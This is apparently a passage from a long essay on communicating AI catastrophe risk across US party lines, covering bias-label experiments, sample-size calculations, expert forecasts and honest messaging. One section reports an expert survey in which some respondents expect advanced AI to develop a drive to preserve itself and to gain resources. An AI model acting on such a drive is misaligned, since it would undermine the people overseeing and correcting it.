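Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens. The control group saw a blank screen. A second group read that chatbots can be biased, without being told in which direction, and that AI companies try to correct this. The other two groups read warnings that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed toward the party they opposed. The stronger warning also discussed the possible politics of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans who got this version saw him with Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic House speaker, and Democrats saw him with Trump.

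Agreement with the mistaken belief, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 points after the milder party warning and 0.86 points after the stronger one. The stronger warning cut persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). Participants who saw it were also less likely to abandon the mistaken belief completely (22.1%, compared with 34.4% in the control group).

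This is hardening rather than backfire, because the conversations still moved people toward the economists' view. No group read the warning without then having a conversation, so the label could have shifted opinion by itself. That is unlikely, because a warning about ChatGPT's training data contains no information about rent control. The effects of both party warnings also differed significantly from that of the general bias warning, so the effect depended on the partisan direction of the bias.

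The reason for the hardening is more difficult to establish. Participants may have given less weight to a speaker with a known slant, as a person who only wants to be right should, and several results fit that explanation. The warnings had similar effects on Republicans and Democrats. The effects were not noticeably larger on strong partisans or on people who especially dislike the other party, and the warnings worked whether or not the participant's own party favors the mistaken belief. If participants had mainly been defending their party, the most loyal should have resisted most.

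DiGiuseppe and Robison think the transcripts suggest something else. People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more with the chatbot, and there was little sign that they dismissed it or lost interest. The researchers see this as closest to motivated reasoning, in which people look for objections that suit their side. But someone who cared only about the truth would also have a reason to question a source harder after learning it was slanted. The experiment can't show which of these motives people had.

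Its result applies to AI warnings better than most older research does. The label was attached to the speaker, as it would be if a Democratic senator warned a Republican about AI. And most people in the control group had no strong view of ChatGPT's politics, just as few people know the politics of those who warn about AI catastrophe. The result applies less well because economists mostly agree on the six subjects, while experts disagree about AI catastrophe. The experiment also can't show whether a friendly label makes an argument more persuasive, because nobody heard that ChatGPT was biased toward their own party.

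### Designing the missing experiment

An experiment on AI warnings would need to vary the argument and the label independently, as Tappin, Berinsky and Rand did for 24 other policy issues. It would randomly assign Republicans and Democrats to six groups.

| | No label | In-party label | Out-party label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No argument** | A neutral text | One sentence: politicians from the reader's own party warn that AI could cause a catastrophe | The same sentence about the other party |
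| **Argument** | Reasons to expect a catastrophe, from an unnamed writer | The same reasons from politicians in the reader's own party | The same reasons from the other party |

Respondents would then all estimate, from 0 to 100, how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe this century. As in the invented survey described earlier, comparing the cells would distinguish a shift in opinion from hardening. The researchers should also compare odds, because some respondents will start near zero.

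The labels could be truthful, since politicians in both parties have called for testing advanced AI systems. The researchers would need several politicians from each party, because people respond to more than a famous senator's party when they see his name. They should also ask respondents which party they think worries more about AI. Respondents who already have an answer will associate the issue with a party even without a label, and the "no label" groups will include more of them each year. If Congress has a party-line vote on AI safety in 2027, the experiment will be harder to do afterward.

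Two more conditions would test the effect of a party leader dismissing the danger, as happened in September 2026. One group would read that their own party's leaders think the warnings are exaggerated. Another would read the same statement followed by the unlabeled argument.

A conjoint experiment would be a cheaper alternative. Respondents choose repeatedly between invented options whose features vary at random, so each person provides several answers. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used one to study AI regulation and found that people who saw AI as a risk preferred safety over innovation by a much wider margin than people who did not. A conjoint can also vary which party sponsors a rule, but that would measure the effect on support for the rule, not on belief in a catastrophe.

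### How many people it would take

The number of respondents depends on how widely people's answers vary. If they spread evenly from 0 to 100, the standard deviation would be about 29, so 28 is a reasonable guess. Suppose the argument raises the average by 5 points. The standard error of the difference between two groups of n people is

28 × √(2/n)

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which requires the effect to be about 2.8 times its standard error. Setting 2.8 × 28 × √(2/n) equal to 5 gives an n of about 490 people per group, so testing the argument alone would take fewer than 1,000 people.

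Suppose the out-party label halves the argument's effect, from 5 points to 2.5. The researchers now have to detect a change of 2.5 points by comparing four cells, and the standard error is

28 × √(4/n)

Setting 2.8 times this standard error equal to 2.5 gives about 3,900 people per cell. That is eight times the 490 needed for the argument alone, because the two extra cells double the number and the smaller effect quadruples it. All six cells together would need about 23,600 people, or about twice that to show halving separately among Republicans and among Democrats.

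The table gives the number for other sizes of hardening. The last row uses the 28% reduction that DiGiuseppe and Robison found.

| What the label does to a 5-point effect | Effect with the label | Change to detect | People per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes it | 0 | 5 | 980 |
| Halves it | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3,900 |
| Cuts it by 28% | 3.6 | 1.4 | 12,500 |

DiGiuseppe and Robison needed only about 540 people per group to detect a 28% reduction because their conversations moved people by more than 0.8 standard deviations. By comparison, a 5-point change on the catastrophe question is less than 0.2 standard deviations. The researchers also had each person's earlier answer as a baseline, so they could compare two groups instead of four.

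The simplest way to reduce the sample size is therefore to use a stronger argument. If the argument moved people by 10 points instead of 5, detecting that a label halves its effect would take about 980 people per cell instead of 3,900. A conversation or a full article might move people that much, where a paragraph would not. The researchers could also ask people for their probability beforehand and adjust for it. If the earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.8, a study of a 5-point argument would need about 1,400 people per cell instead of 3,900. But people who have just written down a number may be reluctant to change it, which could hide some of the effect.

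### Why a small study can miss hardening

Suppose a label halves a 5-point effect, and researchers run the four-cell experiment needed to test this at different sizes. The table shows how often they would find statistically significant hardening, and the margin of error around their estimate of it.

| People per cell | Chance of detecting the halving | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7% | ±11 |
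| 250 | 11% | ±7 |
| 490 | 17% | ±5 |
| 1,000 | 29% | ±3.5 |
| 2,000 | 51% | ±2.5 |
| 3,900 | 80% | ±1.8 |

A team with 490 people per cell could measure the argument's effect well but would still miss the hardening five times out of six. If it estimated the hardening at exactly zero, the margin of error would run from −5 to +5, which includes both a label that cancels the argument's whole effect and one that doubles it. A finding of no significant hardening would be accurate, but readers would learn almost nothing about the label from it.

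*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang 2026) describes an experiment registered in August 2026. Participants first say what they expect AI to do. Some then reflect on their economic identity and others on their cultural identity, while a baseline group does neither. Everyone divides $100 among four organizations that deal with different consequences of AI and gives their views on policy. The experiment resembles Gennaioli and colleagues' work on economic and cultural enemies, applied to AI. It does not use party labels. Wang has not posted results.

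Wang plans to recruit 600 to 800 people. With 600, the trial could reliably detect a difference of 0.28 standard deviations, or 8 points on the catastrophe scale, between two of its three groups. It could reliably detect that the exercise affects one identity group more than another only if the effects differed by at least 0.56 standard deviations, or 16 points. Few arguments move people by 16 points in total, so a trial of this size could detect only a very large difference in how two identity groups respond.

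Small studies are also misleading when they find a significant effect. With 490 people per cell, an estimate of hardening has to reach about 5 points to be significant. That is twice the true value in this example, so only studies that overestimate it by chance will succeed. If journals prefer significant results, readers will see a few reports that labels make arguments ineffective, but not the five out of six studies that found no significant effect. This is a reason to doubt the size of the effect in small early experiments such as Cohen's, even if the effect is real.

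To show that a label does not harden opinion, rather than only that they found no hardening, researchers should decide beforehand how much hardening would matter, then show that their margin of error excludes that much. If they estimate zero hardening, ruling out a halving of a 5-point effect would take a margin below 2.5 points, or about 1,900 people per cell. Jungherr and colleagues applied this kind of test to party favorability and could conclude that news of AI deception had not substantially changed it.

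## Communicating uncertain forecasts of catastrophe

An experiment on AI warnings would ask people to rate the likelihood of a catastrophe from 0 to 100, but nobody knows the right answer. A meteorologist who often announces a 10% chance of rain can check whether it rains on about one in ten of those days. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no earlier cases to count, and the worst kind could happen only once.

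Waiting for the outcome would not settle which forecast was better either. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 10%, another puts it at 1%, and no catastrophe occurs. The first gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second gave it 99%, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.91. Someone who had trusted them equally would lower the probability that the first had the better estimate from 50% to about 48%. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence for the first forecast, but that evidence would come too late to help anyone prepare.

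### Estimates from under 1% to above 95%

Individual experts' estimates of the risk of catastrophe range from nearly 0 to nearly 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, 20% for Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, and more than 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives less than 1% for Yann LeCun, a third pioneer. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk of extinction at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't slow down together.

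Partisans can therefore find a real expert to support whatever estimate suits them. After Trump called the warnings exaggerated, a Republican who agreed with him could quote LeCun, and a Democrat who wanted to show that Trump was reckless could quote Yudkowsky.

Experts also often estimate different things. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, where "catastrophic" included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), another expert panel estimated the chance of AI killing more than 10% of humanity. Its median estimate for 2030 was 0.08% if AI advances slowly and 1% if it advances rapidly. A headline could truthfully say that experts see more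 than a 10% chance of AI catastrophe within five years, but most readers would picture something far worse than a $100 billion loss.

Forecasts can also lose their conditions when people repeat them. Williams's 70% assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown, and Irving's 50% came without a date. Repeating only the numbers would make the two men seem closer to agreement than they may be.

### A tournament that changed few minds

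In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people who disagreed about catastrophic risks could persuade each other. From June to October, 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts) and 89 experts estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. They exchanged reasons and could earn money for persuading others. Few changed their minds, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the superforecasters and experts disagreed more about AI than about any other danger.

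The table shows the tournament's AI estimates, which Rose Hadshar summarized with the institute, and two later sets of answers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports the 2023 figure, and the 2026 figures come from the institute's expert panel. All are medians except the 2023 figure, which is a mean. A few very high answers can pull a mean far above the typical answer.

| Who answered | Event | Estimate |
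|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | 2.13% |
| Experts, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | 12% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, within 100 years | 14.4% |
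| Experts, 2026, if AI advances slowly | AI kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI advances rapidly | AI kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

Participants who commented on the tournament's results blamed its format for the lack of persuasion. They had exchanged written notes with mostly anonymous teammates, replies could take more than a week, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One participant also wondered whether strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness", which would mean that something like party loyalty can arise even among people paid to be accurate.

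A skeptic could also discount the experts because about 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement. The experts may have been drawn to it because they were already concerned, or they may have become concerned through it. An outsider can't tell which, and has the same difficulty with a Democratic activist who warns about AI.

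By 2025 the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its follow-up, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that this would happen by then, and experts 8.6%. Across four such measures of AI progress, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%.

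This is a reason to trust the experts more on the speed of AI progress, but speed is only part of the risk. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people who forecast well were no more or less worried about the long term than those who forecast badly. So track records can't yet show whose estimate of catastrophe to believe. The next large set of questions will resolve in 2030.

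People will, however, be able to observe how fast AI progresses. The 2026 panel judged a catastrophe by 2100 about five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. "Rapid" meant AI that could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The panel's optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity. Two people who put the risk at 2% and 10% may therefore be disagreeing about the pace of AI, which events over the next few years could settle.

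The public thinks a smaller disaster is less likely than the forecasters do. The institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Warnings about these risks would have wide expert support, unlike warnings about extinction.

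People who want a neutral estimate of the risk might ask a chatbot. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered a question that AI researchers had already answered. The models' answers are not independent evidence, since they learned from text in which people had already argued about the number. A chatbot can also be given a partisan label, as DiGiuseppe and Robison did when they told people that ChatGPT leaned toward the other party.

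### Why experts disagree

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, to find out why they see the risk so differently. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could always switch them off. The other saw advanced AI as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself. Field also noted that online arguments were becoming tribal, with each side calling the other names such as "doomer" and "accelerationist".

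The survey's general questions obscured this split. Although 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Politicians on opposite sides of the issue could each quote one of these percentages and claim that experts agree with them.

Field found that the least worried experts also knew the least about safety research. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term refers to the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would have reasons to protect itself and gain resources.

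He suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity and not from rejecting the arguments, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Worry may also have led people to read the safety literature. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship program.

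Field also randomly assigned participants to read one of four texts, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Opinions barely changed after any of them, which Field took as a sign that the two outlooks are stable. But only 87 people finished that part, about 22 per text, and a comparison of two groups that small can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. Few short texts change opinions that much, so the result is weak evidence about how readily experts change their minds.

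The split among experts isn't about political parties, which makes it hard for voters to interpret. Kahan's explanation of why most science causes no political conflict depends on each group having members who can recognize sound research. When those members disagree for reasons outsiders can't follow, ordinary voters have more reason to look at which politicians agree with which experts.

### Odds, words and ranges

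People can give very different probabilities depending on whether a question asks for odds or percentages. The institute also surveyed the public for its 2022 tournament. A commenter on the results pointed out that estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the survey asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when it asked for percentages. An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the size of the difference had surprised the team.

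Commenters suspected anchoring, the drift of people's answers toward numbers they have just seen or have in mind. People mostly see percentages in contexts such as elections, where 5% is small, and odds in contexts such as lotteries, where one in a million is normal. The employee guessed that experts would be less affected because they already had considered views. A poll's average probability of AI catastrophe can therefore depend heavily on the answer format, and comparing a percentage from one poll with odds from another is pointless.

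Words leave even more room for interpretation. The United Nations panel that assesses climate science assigns fixed probability ranges to terms such as "very likely", which means at least 90%. David Budescu, Han-Hui Por and Stephen Broomell found in *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2012) that Americans read these terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Readings also varied with ideology and beliefs about climate change. Printing the numbers beside the words brought readings closer to the intended meaning.

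Polls about AI use the same kind of vocabulary. A Republican and a Democrat could both tell Politico's pollsters that the risk of AI destroying humanity was "significant" when one meant 2% and the other 30%. They could also have the same number in mind and disagree about whether it was significant.

Ranges look more precise, but readers have to guess which part is most likely. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an early study by Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic, who told Americans that a chemical in drinking water would most likely cause cancer in 1 person in a million, though the real figure might lie anywhere between zero and 10 per million. About half of the respondents thought the highest number was correct.

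Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues asked people how likely they thought each value within a range was. According to *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, most people thought either that all the values were equally likely or that the middle ones were more likely, and a few thought the extremes were most likely. Adding a best estimate and a level of confidence led fewer people to think that all the values were equally likely or that the extremes were most likely.

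The same team then tested whether people's politics and wishes affect how they interpret a range. In two studies, reported in *Seeing What You Want to See* (2017), motives and worldviews influenced people's answers, even after the researchers accounted for skill with numbers and reasoning ability. The bias weakened when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear, for instance with a graph, and in one case practically disappeared. None of these studies was about AI, but a range from 1% to 20% leaves more room for biased interpretation than most ranges do, because its top is twenty times its bottom.

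### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Campaigners might leave uncertainty out because they fear that admitting it makes them less believable. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, in which 5,780 people read facts on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of the loss came from verbal hedges rather than numerical ranges.

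Lauren Howe and colleagues (2019) studied forecasts of sea-level rise in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*. Americans who read a prediction with both its best and worst cases trusted scientists more, and accepted the message more readily, than those who read only the most likely outcome. Adding only the worst case did not help. The benefit vanished when the text added that nobody could calculate the full effects because storm surges are unpredictable.

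Sea-level scientists can often defend a best and a worst case with physical measurements, but an honest forecaster of AI catastrophe has to admit that her range might itself be wrong. In the sea-level experiment, a similar admission canceled the trust gained by giving a range. The AI forecaster would probably lose that extra trust too, but the experiment gives little reason to think she would end up worse off than if she had stated a single number.

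### Extinction as a theme

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* is the most direct test of extinction as a campaign message, but it measured only what motivates people to act. In October 2025, the researchers tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and, in each set, chose the messages most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition.

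Jobs scored highest, followed by children's safety. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse, with existential risk last. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

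This method ranks the 18 messages against each other, so the ranking could look the same whether all of them would have moved people to act or none would have. No participants read a neutral text for comparison, and the researchers did not ask whether any message changed people's estimate of the danger. A person can find a warning about extinction convincing and still be more willing to sign a petition about her job.

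The weapons result also suggests that people don't ignore all catastrophes, since the theme of an attack with a weapon that AI helped design appealed especially to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People may respond poorly to extinction because they can't picture how it would happen. Or conservatives may respond to weapons because national security is already one of their main issues, in which case the theme could itself carry a faint party label.

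Some critics complain that extinction warnings are so effective that they draw attention away from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in the University of Zurich experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks, but not less concerned about harms such as bias. Participants were much more worried about the immediate harms throughout. Campaigners on the two subjects are therefore probably not competing for a limited amount of public concern, at least over the few minutes that a survey lasts.

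The two studies are compatible, since a headline about extinction can raise concern about extinction and still be a poor way to get signatures. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that campaigners should open with something else, though its writer does not deny the risk. The post also cites a survey in five countries in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Other polls found more concern. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reported that it held steady at about 60%, and in September 2026 Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The questions and countries differ, so the case that warnings have been failing is weaker than the 36% figure suggests.

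### One forecast in four versions

Suppose 100 experts estimate the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Their median answer is 5%, and the middle half of the answers range from 1% to 20%. These numbers are invented, but the spread is typical of real surveys. A communicator could report these estimates in at least four ways.

| Version | Text | Likely effect | Strength of the evidence |
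|---|---|---|---|
| Bare number | "Experts put the chance at 5%." | Most readers remember the number but don't learn that experts disagree | Fair |
| Range | "Experts put the chance between 1% and 20%." | Readers lean toward the end that suits them | Fair, but not from AI |
| Range, middle and reasons | "The middle estimate is 5%, and half of the experts are between 1% and 20%. The more worried expect AI to advance too fast for governments. The less worried expect smaller accidents to bring strict rules in time." | Readers differ less over the number, with little or no loss of trust | Fair for the number, weak for the reasons |
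| The same, from two politicians | A Republican and a Democrat read the third version together | Neither party's supporters discount it much | Moderate, by analogy |

Giving only the number is clear and probably doesn't reduce trust at first. The problem arises when someone later quotes LeCun or Yudkowsky and the audience learns that experts disagree. Climate campaigners can truthfully repeat that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, but there is no similar agreement on a 5% chance of AI catastrophe.

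The plain range represents disagreement more honestly, but it is also the format readers can most easily interpret to suit their existing views. If a skeptical reader settles on 3% and a worried one on 15%, they end up 12 percentage points apart after reading the same sentence. A poll would show a party gap if most of the skeptical readers were Republicans and most of the worried ones were Democrats. Studies by Dieckmann and colleagues support the prediction that readers favor the part of a range that fits their views, but nobody has measured how large the gap would be for AI.

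A middle estimate gives both readers the same starting point and is the best-supported improvement of the four. The case for adding reasons is more indirect. Tappin and Mckay found that information about a policy reduced the influence of party cues, and reasons for a forecast might do the same. Reasons would also show readers that experts disagree about how fast AI will advance and how governments will respond, questions people can think about without knowing computer science. But a longer text loses more readers, and most people will see only the headline.

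The nearest evidence for the version with two politicians comes from the pandemic. In the seven-country experiment, people supported a plan from a coalition or from nonpartisan experts about as much as one from their own side, and more than one from the other side. The pair would therefore mainly keep the forecast from losing support in either party, and an independent scientist might do that equally well. If a Democrat read it alone, Republicans would probably respond less, perhaps by about a quarter, as DiGiuseppe and Robison found for chatbots. That figure is a guess here, since their subject was economics.

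Two politicians could also do some harm, because hearing politicians talk about AI risk might lead a viewer who had never thought of it as political to start doing so. The pair would be more useful once the subject already had a party label than now, among people who have not yet heard one.

### Should a party own the issue?

Some advocates of AI safety would give up a great deal to keep the issue out of party politics. They fear that one party will come to oppose safety measures as part of its identity, and block or repeal them whenever it governs. They recommend appealing to widely shared values, using spokespeople from both parties, and keeping some distance from older disputes such as the one over biased algorithms. Some also want companies and governments to publish standard safety tests and incident reports, so that both parties argue from the same facts. Their favorite precedents are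 aviation safety and the protection of the ozone layer, where experts agreed on technical rules before the parties took sides.

Their opponents answer that an issue everyone mildly supports tends to make little progress. A party that owns an issue puts it in its platform, makes its members vote for it and expects voters to reward them. Few voters in Jain's poll ranked AI among their most important issues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* similarly argues that when the public doesn't rank an issue highly, officials and organized interests decide the outcome, and that in the United States the technology industry is well placed to win. It doesn't call for a party to own the issue.

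American climate policy shows both the benefit and the risk of one party owning an issue. Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the country's largest investment in clean energy, without a single Republican vote, after years of appeals to both parties had failed to produce such a law. Republicans cut back many of its tax credits in 2025, as soon as they had the power to, which left the law much weaker. Such reversals do more harm to some policies than to others. A one-time grant has achieved its purpose by the time the other party wins, but a requirement to test every new AI model does little good if it lapses every few years.

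Timing currently strengthens the case for neutrality, at least on federal law. Trump can veto the new Democratic Congress's bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a bill with only Democratic votes can't become law before then unless he signs it. Such a bill could still define the party's position for 2029, which supporters of ownership may want, or prompt individual states to act sooner. But people who think the danger could arrive before 2029 need Republican votes to pass a federal law in time.

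Advocates can't keep an issue neutral by themselves. Trump attacked the "doomers", and Democratic campaigns ran against data centers. Axios noted during the June primaries that the industry's own spending had made AI more visible to voters.

Public First Action, the center of the AI safety network in the midterms, has tried to work inside both parties. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) describes its three political committees, one supporting Republicans, one supporting Democrats and one bipartisan. This lets Republican voters hear about AI safety from Republican candidates instead of from the other party. Most of the network's Republicans lost in November, when their party did badly overall, so it is still unclear whether the strategy can keep a Republican wing in Congress.

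The research on labels doesn't settle the dispute over party ownership. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's 24-issue experiment suggests that people can still respond to arguments after their leader has taken the other side, which makes party ownership look less dangerous. But the climate polls suggest that a partisan gap can still last for decades. Someone who needs a majority of the public to believe in the risk might accept party ownership, while someone who needs both parties in Congress to vote for the same rule has more reason to worry about it.

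### Choosing a messenger and shading a number

Advocates on both sides of that dispute want to persuade people, and some ways of persuading are more honest than others. Asking a Republican governor to present a forecast to Republicans changes who will listen but not the forecast, so a listener who checks it will find what the governor told her. Telling Republicans the risk is 5% because they dislike alarm, and Democrats that it is 20% because they expect it, misleads at least one group about what the speaker believes.

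The choice of messenger can also mislead. People give extra weight to a counter-stereotypical messenger because they assume she had reasons to stay silent and spoke anyway. That assumption is false if a campaign paid her to read its script, or if she runs a company that would gain from the rule she recommends. In either case, the audience ought to know about her incentive.

A speaker can slant a probability without giving a false number. She can quote the top of a range as if it were typical, leave out a condition such as "if there is no regulation", or call a $100 billion loss a "catastrophe" in front of people who will imagine extinction. She can also ask the public for odds when she wants a low estimate and for percentages when she wants a high one. People who want to dismiss the risk can use the same methods in reverse, for example by quoting the superforecasters' 0.38% without mentioning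 that the same group badly underestimated AI's progress.

Shading would also tend to stop working once people noticed it. If a group quotes the highest available number whatever it believes, people learn nothing about its members' beliefs when it says 20%. The likelihood ratio is 1, as it was for the activist who would warn whether or not the danger was real. Republicans who caught one AI safety campaign exaggerating might also discount the next warning from a scientist who had not, for a reason unrelated to party loyalty.

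A campaigner who mainly fears extinction but talks to parents about chatbots and children may be sincere about both. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* recommends a similar strategy, using public anger over present harms to win testing, audits and liability rules that would also reduce the larger danger. It concedes that the campaign could end in symbolic measures, such as age limits on chatbots, or provoke opponents into calling the whole subject a moral panic. The strategy is honest if the campaigner believes what she says about children and will say, when asked, that she also worries about extinction. Denying or hiding that worry would be deceptive, and would let her opponents truthfully accuse her of a hidden agenda.

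An honest communicator could write down one forecast, with its definition, date, conditions, middle estimate and range, and give the same text to every audience, so that Republicans and Democrats hear the same number. She could still choose a veteran to read it in one town and a nurse in another, and open with power grids for one audience and pathogens for another.
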